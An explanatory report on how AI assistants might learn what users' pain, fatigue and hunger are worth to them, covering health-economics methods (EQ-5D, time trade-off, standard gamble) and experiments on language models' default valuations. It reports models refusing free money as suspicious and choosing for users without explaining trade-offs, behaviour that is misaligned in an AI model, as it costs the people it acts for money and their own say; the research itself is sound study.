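# How AI assistants can learn what a user's pain, fatigue and hunger are worth to them

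## The decision an assistant faces and what it needs to know

Preference elicitation means finding out how much one thing is worth to a person in terms of another. Health economists use it to put numbers on pain, disability and other conditions, mostly so that public bodies can compare treatments. AI assistants that book, order and advise on people's behalf now have a use for it too. They will sometimes trade a user's physical comfort against money, time or the benefit of a treatment, and they can do this well only if they have some idea of what the comfort is worth to that user.

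A user has ordered dinner and is waiting for it at home. The delivery service offers €10 if the food can come an hour later, and the user has left the assistant to answer such messages. There is no other food in the house, and the shops are shut until morning. The delay would put nobody in danger, but the user would be hungry for another hour. The assistant has to decide whether to accept the offer.

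In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) put offers of this kind to six language models. The sum at which a model began to accept the extra hour ranged from under €0.10 to about €52. Either end of that range could plausibly describe a real person. A student who is short of money and often skips meals might be glad of €2, while someone who gets a migraine when they miss a meal might refuse €50. The assistant does not know which of them it is working for.

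Two other cases are closer to medical care. A user with back pain has a painkiller that works but causes drowsiness, and asks the assistant whether to take it before an afternoon of desk work. Another user, who tires easily, has a doctor's appointment in 28 days, and the assistant finds a clinic two hours away by bus that can see them in two days. Neither case involves a payment, and part of each question is factual. A pharmacist can say how drowsy the drug makes most people and whether it is safe with the user's other medicines, but has no special authority on how much drowsiness this user would put up with to be rid of the pain.

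### From a preference to an exchange rate

A person prefers one option to another if they would pick it when they could have either. These preferences only rank the options. To decide whether to accept an offer, the assistant needs to know how much each option is worth to the person.

Suppose the hungry user would turn down €5 for the extra hour but would take €20. At some sum in between, say €12, the late dinner with the money and the prompt dinner without it seem equally good. Economists call this the indifference point. It gives an exchange rate, which is how much of one good a person would give to avoid one unit of a discomfort or take to endure it. Here the rate is €12 per hour of hunger, so the assistant should decline €10. If the indifference point were €4, it should accept, and the user would be €6 better off.

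The same arithmetic gives the cost of a mistake. If an assistant accepts €10 on behalf of a user whose indifference point is €12, the user loses the equivalent of €2 and may never notice. If the indifference point is €50, the loss is €40. An assistant needs only a rough estimate of a user's exchange rate when the offer is far from any plausible value, but it needs a more precise one when the offer falls in the middle of the plausible range.

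An exchange rate can be expressed in hours or days instead of money. For the painkiller, the rate is the number of drowsy hours the user would accept in return for one hour free of pain. For the appointment, it is the amount of tiring travel they would accept for each day less of waiting. The trip makes sense if waiting 26 fewer days is worth four hours on buses to them. A rate can also change. The second hour without food may be worse than the first, and a user may refuse a journey on a bad day that they would otherwise find only dull.

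### Describing health and putting a number on it

Health economists start from a health state, which is a short description of a person's health, such as "moderate pain, no problems walking". The EQ-5D is a widely used questionnaire for describing health states. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022) describe its five-level version, the EQ-5D-5L, in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*. It covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Respondents report no, slight, moderate, severe or extreme problems on each. For mobility, self-care and usual activities, the worst level is "unable" instead of "extreme". Five levels on five dimensions make 3,125 possible states, each identified by a five-digit code, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state.

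The user with back pain might be in state 11131, with moderate pain and no other problems. After the tablet the pain drops to slight, but drowsiness causes slight trouble with work, so the code becomes 11221. The codes alone don't settle which state is better, because they rank two states only when one is at least as good on every dimension, as 11121 is compared with 11131. Any other comparison depends on how much each dimension matters, and that has to come from people. The EQ-5D is also rather coarse for an assistant's purposes. It has no separate dimension for tiredness, drowsiness or hunger, so a user could report them only indirectly, as discomfort or as difficulty with usual activities.

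A health utility is a number for how good a health state is, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. One way to measure it is to look for an indifference point in years of life instead of euros. Wiedermann and Frick (2014), in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, give the example of a person who finds ten years with frequent headaches about as good as seven years without them. The utility of living with frequent headaches is then seven divided by ten, or 0.7.

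Multiplying utility by time in years gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.7 amount to 7 QALYs, so a treatment that ended the headaches for that decade would add 3. In principle, the same calculation works for any length of time, so one hour at 0.7 loses 18 minutes of healthy life, or roughly 0.00003 of a QALY. But the calculation does not establish whether a person's feelings about an hour of headache follow from what they said about ten years of it.

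### What people say, what they do and how it feels

An assistant can learn about an exchange rate by asking the user or by looking at what they have done. Economists call the first kind of evidence stated preferences and the second observed, or revealed, preferences. Real choices are useful evidence because something was at stake, but the assistant usually can't see the reasons behind them. If the user paid €3 last month to get a meal 20 minutes sooner, the assistant might infer that avoiding an hour of hunger is worth at least €9 to them. That could be wrong if guests were coming that night, or if the app had ticked the box for fast delivery and the user never noticed.

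Asking users is also difficult, because they have nothing at stake when they answer a hypothetical question. A deeper problem, which Wiedermann and Frick draw from the literature on health surveys, is that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already hold. Few users have ever wondered what an hour of hunger is worth to them. If they form an answer on the spot, the wording, the order of the options and the first number mentioned can all affect it. Respondents may also adjust their answers to fit what they think is fair or acceptable.

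What a person wants beforehand can also differ from how the thing feels when it comes. A user may say after a large lunch that a late dinner is no problem, and think otherwise at nine in the evening. Wiedermann and Frick list several reasons why people misjudge health in this way. People forecast their own feelings poorly. Healthy people who imagine an illness focus on what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same, while patients often adapt to their condition and come to rate it more favourably. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. One meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) found no significant difference between patients' valuations and those of the general public, but a later, larger one suggests that they differ.

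This is partly a practical problem for an assistant and partly a question of which of the user's judgments should count. Suppose the user sincerely agreed to the delay at noon and sincerely regrets it at nine. Better measurement can show how much the two preferences differ, but it can't by itself determine which one the assistant should follow.

### Averages for public budgets, answers for one user

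Health economists developed most of their methods to help public health services choose which treatments to fund from a limited budget. Suppose a drug would raise 1,000 patients from a utility of 0.6 to 0.7 for five years. It yields 1,000 × 0.1 × 5 = 500 QALYs, which the service can compare with what the same money would buy elsewhere. To do this for any treatment, the service needs a value set, a table with a utility for every state the questionnaire can describe. These utilities commonly come from members of the general public.

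Nobody can sit through questions about 3,125 states, so researchers using the standard methods ask each person about a few states and fit a statistical model to everyone's answers together. Schneider and colleagues estimate that this requires hundreds, if not thousands, of participants. The resulting table describes a population but doesn't necessarily describe any individual in it. When the same researchers built a personal utility function (a value set made from one person's own answers) for each of 50 people in the UK, they found that preferences varied considerably among them.

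An average is reasonable for setting a budget, since the service makes one decision for everybody, but it can be close to useless for an assistant. If half of all users would delay dinner for €4 and the other half only for €20, the average is €12. An assistant that relies on that average will decline every offer of €10 and be wrong for half its users, even if the average is exact.

The discomforts differ too, because valuation surveys cover severe problems that last for years, whereas an assistant will mostly deal with an hour of hunger, a dull ache or a tiring afternoon. The standard trade-off questions also take time and need highly motivated respondents, and Wiedermann and Frick consider them hardly feasible without a trained interviewer or a computer program. A research participant may accept such an interview, but a user deciding about €10 and a pizza will not.

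An assistant's needs therefore come down to four tests, and the rest of this report applies them to each method in turn:

1. One person. The method has to give a usable value for an individual user, and not just for a group to which the user belongs.
2. Short and mild discomforts. It has to work for hours or days of ordinary pain, fatigue or hunger.
3. Few questions. The effort it asks of the user has to be small in proportion to the decisions it will inform.
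4. Answers that still hold next month. If the assistant asks again later and the user's circumstances have not changed, the answer should be much the same.

The fourth test rules out answers that change when nothing else has. A user whose back has got worse ought to give a different answer about painkillers, and an assistant that kept using the old one would be making a mistake. The tests also conflict, because an assistant that asks fewer questions has to fill in more from what other people said, which brings its estimate closer to the average.

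### What assistants could do by late 2026

The early appointment is the closest of the three cases to everyday practice. In August 2026, the US company Zocdoc connected its online booking service for doctors' appointments to Google's Gemini assistant. Adult users in the United States can compare live openings among more than 200,000 providers and book a virtual or in-person visit inside the chat (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini*). In October, Zocdoc opened search and booking to AI agents more generally, provided that they register and get the patient's consent before making or cancelling an appointment (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

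Meta's assistant, Muse, joined in December. It can also check how much the user still has to pay before their insurer contributes (the remaining deductible). Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*, reports that, by Zocdoc's count, bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September. The number of bookings isn't given, so this is better evidence that they are growing than of how many there are.

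Zocdoc says its appointments typically take place within 24 to 72 hours of booking, compared with a US average wait of more than 31 days. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a 2025 survey that found an average wait of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor in US cities. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zocdoc's, because people who book through Zocdoc may be the ones looking for the soonest appointment. Even so, an assistant that searches by date can find an appointment weeks earlier but an hour further away, and it needs a rule for deciding when the journey is worth it. The booking service has no particular reason to supply that rule. Zocdoc tells providers that they pay a fee for bookings made through Gemini, and that fee doesn't depend on how much the journey tires the patient.

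Amazon's Health AI covers more of the path from symptom to treatment. It began in the app of One Medical, Amazon's primary care business, and moved to Amazon's main website and shopping app on 10 March 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported. Amazon says it helps users choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care, books visits with One Medical and arranges medication renewals. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026) describes how, by late October, a Prime member who asked about a symptom could get a clinician's response and have a prescription delivered. Users already face the kind of trade-off at issue here when they choose between a video call and a clinic visit, because a video call spares a user in pain the journey but doesn't allow a physical examination. For reminders, Amazon sells Bee, a wearable device that turns the wearer's conversations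 into summaries and to-do lists. Amazon (2026) markets it for daily life in general.

The painkiller case calls for advice, and ChatGPT has the largest reported audience for advice of this kind. More than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since July, US adults have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data, and ChatGPT can then help them consider options a doctor has discussed or plan gentler weekend activities after an injury. An earlier version, which OpenAI presented in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), could explain the trade-offs between insurance plans and turn a meal plan into a grocery list. OpenAI said then that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. But in a four-week diary study of 25 patients, *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found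 that they used language models to support healthcare decisions and to negotiate those decisions with their clinicians.

It is not yet clear how much clinics will let patients' AI agents do. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, argues that health systems must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

Most of these products involve the user at some point. Zocdoc requires consent for each booking, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. Consent protects the user from an unwanted booking, but by the time the assistant asks "Shall I take the Thursday slot?", it has already passed over other slots. In doing so it has applied some exchange rate between waiting and travelling, whether or not anyone chose that rate. Health records do not contain the user's own exchange rate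 either. With permission, ChatGPT can draw on data that include medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity. An assistant can learn from these that a user slept four hours last night, but not how much the user would give up to avoid a bus journey the next morning.

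## Experiments on AI models that decide without knowing the user's preferences

A model's default valuation is the exchange rate it applies when it knows nothing about the user's own rate. Researchers cannot look this rate up in the model, so they infer it from the model's choices, much as economists do with people. They make the model a series of offers and see which ones it accepts.

### Finding a model's price

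The late-dinner offers of Cedro and colleagues come from an experiment on hunger, waiting, walking and pain, which appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in the magazine Communications of the ACM in September 2026. In the waiting scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment they have already paid for, and can get part of the price back by sitting in a waiting room with a bathroom and snacks. In the walking scenario, the appointment moves to another part of the city, which the user can reach only on foot. This is the closest of the four to a test of fatigue. In the pain scenario, the user is in a study that pays participants to receive electric shocks. The shocks are rated from 0, which is imperceptible, to 100, the level the user has said they would not want to exceed.

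The researchers told each model that the user relied on it to make all their decisions, and that it had to answer "Yes" or "No" and nothing else. They varied the amount of discomfort and the payment, from €0.10 to €1,000, and made every offer five times because the models' answers vary at random. To find a price, they held the discomfort fixed, say at an hour's wait, and raised the payment in 100 steps. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line for the probability of a yes:

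P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the payment, and a and b are the values that best fit the curve to the answers. The "price of inconvenience" is the payment at which the probability is 50%, which equals −a/b. If a were −6 and b were 0.5, the price would be €12, and the model would accept €10 about 27% of the time and €14 about 73% of the time.

Cedro and colleagues took the 50% rule from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), in which models played a game for points and the best-scoring move came with a stated amount of pain for the model itself. The rule also has a basis in how language models work. A model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this step has the same mathematical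 form as the random utility model, which economists use to estimate preferences from people's choices. When "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the 50% point is the offer at which both have the same score, which corresponds to a person's indifference point.

### Six models, six sets of prices

The fitted prices differ enormously from one model to the next.

| Model | One hour's wait | 5 km walk | One hour's hunger | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
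|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

At these prices, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Mixtral would accept €10 for the late dinner, while GPT-4o and Claude would decline it. DeepSeek would therefore wrongly accept the offer for a user whose indifference point is €12, and Claude would wrongly decline it for a user whose indifference point is €4.

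Some models were somewhat more willing than others to accept discomfort for money, but not consistently enough for a developer to correct for it with a single adjustment. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted low payments in every column. But Claude, which required the most for an hour's hunger, accepted a fairly painful shock for less than a tenth of that sum. Mixtral accepted almost any payment for a late dinner but refused every payment up to €1,000 for the shock. It accepted a 5 km walk for €2.84 but refused €1,000 for 10 km. Without experiments that pay people for real pain, we can't tell whether they would want closer to €1 or €149 for such a shock, but the models can't all be right about the same user.

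The prices do follow some sensible patterns. Five of the six models price an hour of hunger at about three to eleven times as much as an hour in a waiting room. Cedro and colleagues also point out that walking 5 km takes roughly an hour, and that every model except GPT-4o gives the walk and the hour's wait similar prices. This is true of the differences in euros, but Gemini's price for the walk is 13 times its price for the wait, compared with four times for GPT-4o.

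### The same offer, a different answer

A high or low price could reflect a defensible view of what comfort is worth. It is harder to defend refusing or undervaluing money that comes with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, yet every model did this in at least one scenario. When the researchers asked why, the models often answered that the offer looked suspicious. People react to free offers similarly, and in real life they may have good reason to, but in the experiment refusing only cost the user the money.

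Some models were also abruptly less likely to accept offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek in the waiting scenario and Llama in the hunger scenario. Llama's fitted price for the hour is €4.19, which implies that it would accept the €10 dinner offer, but it might well refuse €10 after accepting slightly less. The smooth curve can't show such a drop, because its probability of acceptance always rises with the amount offered.

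Wording also affects the models' prices. Cedro and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the waiting scenario and estimated each model's price for the hour again. Six of the eleven versions are below.

| Version | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in English | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| User writes in the first person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
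| Model reasons before answering | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

Language had the largest effect. Other changes barely affected Llama, but in Chinese it went from accepting about €1 to refusing everything up to €1,000. The models might have inferred the local cost of living from the language, but the researchers doubt this because the increases don't match living costs. The type of appointment also affected some models' prices. Mixtral required €31.98 to delay a visit to a family doctor and €2.10 to delay one to a lawyer. For most models, stating the user's gender shifted the price by about the same amount for men and women, so the shift came from mentioning gender at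 all. For one offer, a single blank space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no.

The first-person version is probably the closest to how people write to a chatbot, and the models' prices differ less with it. The highest price is still about seven times the lowest, compared with 55 times in the original wording. However, an agent that handles messages in the background may never receive a request in the user's own words.

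Reasoning step by step before answering removed some of the models' plain errors. DeepSeek and GPT-4o stopped refusing free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused it less often. The refusals at round sums largely disappeared for DeepSeek and Mixtral. But reasoning also lowered every model's price, in Mixtral's case from €7.95 to €0.55, and made each model's answers noisier around its switching point. Nor did it bring the models' prices closer together, and Claude's was still more than 100 times Gemini's for the same hour. This is perhaps to be expected, since a model can work out that €1,000 for nothing is a good deal but not what an hour is worth to a user it knows nothing about.

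Buchanan and Foster offer a partial explanation for the instability. They gave 12 models choices between investments with different returns and risks, without saying how much risk the investor wanted to take. The models almost always rejected an option that was worse in every respect, and they ranked the options consistently. The strength of their preferences was less stable and changed with an option's position in the list or the presence of an irrelevant third option. Such shifts change the decision only when two options are nearly equal. A price of inconvenience is defined as the point where the options are equal, so the method measures models where their decisions are least stable. This is somewhat reassuring for assistants, since most of their decisions will not be between nearly equal options. The explanation does not account for Llama's results in Chinese, where the price rose about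 a thousandfold.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's assistants run on later ones, so the prices in the tables are a poor guide to what a current product would do. Only the waiting scenario has a follow-up. No later study appears to have repeated the hunger and pain offers, or tested tiredness, on 2026 models.

### Newer models and the user's country

That follow-up, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same university. It offered five newer models between $1 and $25 for an hour's wait and added one fact about the user, the country they were in. It covered all 193 United Nations member states and repeated everything with two paraphrases of the prompt. The table gives the average price, in US dollars, for users on each continent.

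| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

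All five models set their highest prices for European users, and all but Mistral set their lowest for African users. The choice of assistant appears to affect the price put on a user's time more than the continent they live on does. For a user in Africa, Mistral's average price is 15 times GLM's, while the largest gap between continents within one model is about sixfold, between GLM's prices for Africa and Europe.

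Some of the newer models are still sensitive to wording. GLM and DeepSeek gave fairly steady answers across the three versions of the prompt, but GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude and Mistral did not. With one paraphrase, Mistral's price was $25 for every country, the highest the design allowed, and Claude's was $25 for most countries. The high averages for these two models are therefore partly an effect of one wording, and they might be higher without the cap. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini are the smaller, cheaper models in their makers' ranges. The researchers left out Gemini 3.5 because it was too expensive to run, but in a pilot with two countries its price was less than $1 for a user in Afghanistan and about $24 for one in Switzerland.

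To see where the differences between countries come from, He and colleagues compared the prices with national statistics. Mean income explained 82% of the variation between countries for DeepSeek and 84% for GLM, but only 24% to 39% for the other models. A survey-based index of how patient people are in each country explained less than 30% for any model. DeepSeek and GLM seem to apply something like a rule that time is worth more where people earn more.

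He and colleagues take no position on whether accepting less on behalf of users in poorer countries is accurate or unfair. They consider some variation reasonable, because wages, living costs and the actual cost of a delay differ, but they note that people may see it as unfair to put different values on human time.

Accepting less money on behalf of users in poorer countries may be more accurate, because a dollar buys more where prices are low and matters more to someone who has few of them. Transport economists already tie the value of time to earnings. According to research cited by He and colleagues, a common figure is about 25% of the after-tax wage, and one review puts it at about 50% in low- and middle-income countries. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi offers $4 for an hour's delay, which the patient would gladly accept. An assistant that refuses anything below the $12 it would require in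 Europe loses the patient that money.

That argument works only if the offer is fixed. If the clinic knows that assistants accept $1 for Kenyan users, it has no reason to offer $4, and the low default then helps keep payments low. Country is also a crude measure of income. An assistant following the same rule would sell a well-paid Nairobi lawyer's time too cheaply and turn down offers that a poor student in Zurich would like to accept.

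### Closer matches with human averages

Some studies do find that models' valuations resemble human ones. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) examined how GPT-4o values travel time. GPT-4o ranked 13 options for the same drive, taken from an earlier survey of human drivers. The options differed in cost, duration and whether there would be trucks on the road. A statistical model then estimated how much each extra dollar and each extra minute lowered an option in the ranking, and the ratio of the two gave a value for an hour of travel. GPT-4o's average was $7.92, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from the human survey, adjusted for inflation.

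This result is compatible with the spread that Cedro and colleagues found. GPT-4o, one of their six models, accepted €5.32 for an hour's wait, which is close to its value for an hour's drive. This match doesn't carry over to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted €0.20.

The match also depends on the options. When Yan and colleagues raised the costs of the 13 drives and left the times unchanged, GPT-4o valued time more highly. For a female graduate in her twenties who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business, their estimates imply a value of about $8 an hour with the original options and about $43 with the most expensive set. Human answers move in the same direction. The traveller's own circumstances had a much smaller effect. With the original options, raising the wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the model's value of time only from $6.74 to $8.77, a weaker response to income than people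 show. An assistant with this default would base its value of an hour largely on the prices of the options it was shown.

Descriptions can have a similar influence. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong with a survey of human guests. People would pay HK$771 extra for a harbour view, while the models' choices implied only HK$116 to HK$511. For access to the hotel's club, people would pay HK$437, while the choices of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 implied HK$849, HK$1,349 and HK$1,874. The club had the longest description of any feature in the prompt. When the researchers cut the part about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. Hotels could presumably get more bookings from AI agents by changing how they describe their features.

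Agents that shop on websites may instead favour saving money. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents with no instructions about the user's values consistently favoured cheaper products and relied on discounts, star ratings and bestseller badges to decide between options. If agents do the same when booking travel or ordering food, a user who states no preference would tend to get the cheap option and the discomfort that comes with it, although nobody has tested this directly.

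*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with people, using a newer model, GPT-5.4, and choices between whole lives. The researchers showed Americans pairs of short life stories, which varied in income, age at death and hardship at work, among other things, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. From nearly 30,000 of these choices, they calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have learned the answers in training. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuations were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted people's choices slightly better, but, as with waiting times, its valuations did not improve and were off by between 50% and 150%.

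Those are valuations of whole lives, and the human answers about good health were too noisy for a useful comparison, so the study is little help in valuing an afternoon of back pain. It does give some idea of how well a good default can serve one person. Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and a randomly chosen person agreed about 66% of the time. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice 74% of the time. The model therefore predicted a person's choice better than a stranger's answer did, but worse than the person's own earlier answer. Adding each respondent's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes made no meaningful difference.

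### Comparing a model with the user it acts for

None of these experiments compares the price a model sets with the price that the particular user it is deciding for would set. Cedro and colleagues used an imaginary user and no human participants. The study by He and colleagues used statistics for whole countries, and the travel and hotel studies used averages from earlier surveys. Abdel Haq and colleagues come closest, because their model and their respondents faced identical choices, but they write that their study cannot reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

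In a direct test, researchers would first find the payment at which each participant becomes indifferent to an hour's delay, and then put the same offers to an assistant acting for that participant. Each disagreement would have a cost in euros, calculated as the €2 and €6 were in the dinner example. The participant's own price would be difficult to establish because it would change with the wording of the question, and an assistant can't be marked wrong against an answer that unstable.

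In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options, to 12 models and 25 physicians. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but most models gave the same recommendation almost every time they were asked. The models' overall priorities mostly fell within the range found among the physicians. However, patients who see different physicians get different views, whereas everyone who uses the same model gets the same one. If a model favours alertness over pain relief by default, it will advise all its users with back pain accordingly, including those who would willingly accept some drowsiness for less pain. Patients can state a preference, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests whether four models then respond to it.

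Most of these designs also force a decision. Cedro and colleagues allowed only "Yes" or "No", which makes the answers easy to count but rules out asking the user or setting out the trade-off. In ordinary conversation, models seldom decide outright. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) covers 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane with two small children. When the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral, at most 3% of answers picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When the notes included a preference for short answers, the figure rose to 38% for a Gemini model and 33% for DeepSeek. A user who once asked for brief replies may therefore get a choice based on the model's default valuation instead of the information they needed to decide for themselves.

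## Trading years of life or risk of death: time trade-off and standard gamble

An assistant that doesn't want to rely on its default valuation has to ask the user. Health economists have two established ways of asking what someone would sacrifice for better health. In the time trade-off (TTO), people say how many years of life they would give up, as in the headache example, and in the standard gamble (SG), they say what risk of dying they would accept. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999. TTO accounted for 40% of the measurements, SG for 29%, and simple ratings for the rest.

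These methods matter even for an assistant that books taxis and never makes decisions about years of life, because the value sets for the earlier, three-level EQ-5D rest mainly on TTO answers, as Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) note in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*. An assistant that looks up a published utility for pain inherits any flaws in those answers. It could also ask its own user the same questions.

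### Two interviews about the same pain

The user with back pain rates it as moderate. *Deriving health state utilities for the numerical pain rating scale* (Dixon, Poole and colleagues, 2011) asked 100 members of the public in Cardiff where "moderate" pain falls on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 4. For the interviews, the user has to imagine the pain staying at that level for ten years.

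In the TTO that Janssen and colleagues tested, the interviewer shows two bars on a screen. Life A is ten years in full health and then death. Life B is ten years with the pain and then death. The user picks Life A because it is better and just as long, so this question mainly checks that they have understood. The interviewer then shortens Life A, following the search order of the original British valuation study. Life A drops to zero years, which means dying at once, then goes to five, and then moves up or down a year at a time. Suppose the user prefers Life B when Life A lasts zero, five, six, seven or eight years, but can't say which life is better when Life A lasts nine. Their indifference point is then nine years.

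That takes seven questions, also the median among the 121 people in Janssen and colleagues' study. They needed about a minute for each health state. Nearly all found the instructions clear, but 60% found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives became equal.

In the standard gamble, the user chooses between living with the pain for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them within a week. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, de Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues (2002) put such choices to 48 patients who had had surgery for oesophageal cancer, and showed the odds on a "chance board". The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* showed the risk as blackened faces in a grid of 100.

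de Boer and colleagues' interviewers began with a 100% chance of success, then offered 0%, then 95%, and went on alternating between high and low chances until the patient had no preference. The user with back pain takes the treatment at 100%, refuses it at 0% and can't decide at 95%. To be rid of the pain, then, this user would give up one year in ten or run a 5% risk of death.

### From the answers to a score

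Both scores come from the general QALY model, which Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) set out in *QALYs without bias?*. In this model, the value of a stretch of life is the utility of the health state multiplied by the utility of its duration:

V(Q, T) = H(Q) × L(T)

H(Q) is the health utility of health state Q, and L(T) is how much T years of life are worth to the person. Multiplying H(Q) by L(T) assumes that a health state is as good or bad in its tenth year as in its first.

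In the TTO, the user found nine healthy years as good as ten years with pain:

H(full health) × L(9) = H(pain) × L(10)

Full health has a utility of 1, so H(pain) = L(9)/L(10). To get a number, researchers assume that a year counts the same whether it is next year or a decade away, so L(T) = T. The score is then 9/10, or 0.90, and in general it is T/10.

The SG needs a rule for risky options. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With a probability p of full health, and with being dead worth 0, indifference means:

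H(pain) × L(10) = p × 1 × L(10) + (1 − p) × 0

L(10) cancels from both sides, leaving H(pain) = p, or 0.95. The SG therefore needs no assumption about how much later years count, but it does assume that people treat a 5% risk as exactly 5%. Both derivations also assume that people judge each option on its own merits rather than as a gain or loss from where they started.

If all these assumptions held, both interviews would give the user the same score. But they often fail, including the model's basic assumption that the value of time in a health state is its utility multiplied by its duration. In the Australian interviews in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026), almost half the participants had preferences that no single utility could describe. They would rather live in a very poor state than die at once, but preferred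 a shorter time in it to a longer one, with tipping points between three months and two years.

In some studies, the length of the imagined life also affects the score, although it shouldn't under the model with L(T) = T. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007), in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, asked 187 people to value the same states over ten years and over their remaining life expectancy. A state with some problems in daily activities and moderate anxiety averaged 0.80 over ten years and 0.70 over remaining life expectancy. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, also found lower scores over the longer period for osteoarthritis. But *Time trade-off*, a review by Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), reports that other studies found no effect or the opposite one.

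### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. The ordinary TTO can't score such a state below 0, because the interviewer has no healthy years left to take away from Life A. The composite TTO of Janssen and colleagues solves this by putting ten healthy years before the ten bad years in Life B. Life A starts as ten healthy years, and the interviewer shortens it until the person finds the two lives equally good. If Life A then has T healthy years, the state's score is (T − 10)/10. For example, someone who finds six healthy years as good as Life B gives the state −0.4.

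The task cannot record a score below −1, even if someone feels that a state is worse than that. One participant in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods* would have given up all ten healthy years and still not accepted the worst state, so she never reached an indifference point. An assistant would meet such cases only with severe pain, since nobody in Dixon and colleagues' interviews gave a negative value to pain below 7 out of 10.

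### Which way the scores err

Standard gamble scores are usually higher than time trade-off scores for the same health state. In 2002 the economist Han Bleichrodt proposed an explanation based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose under risk.

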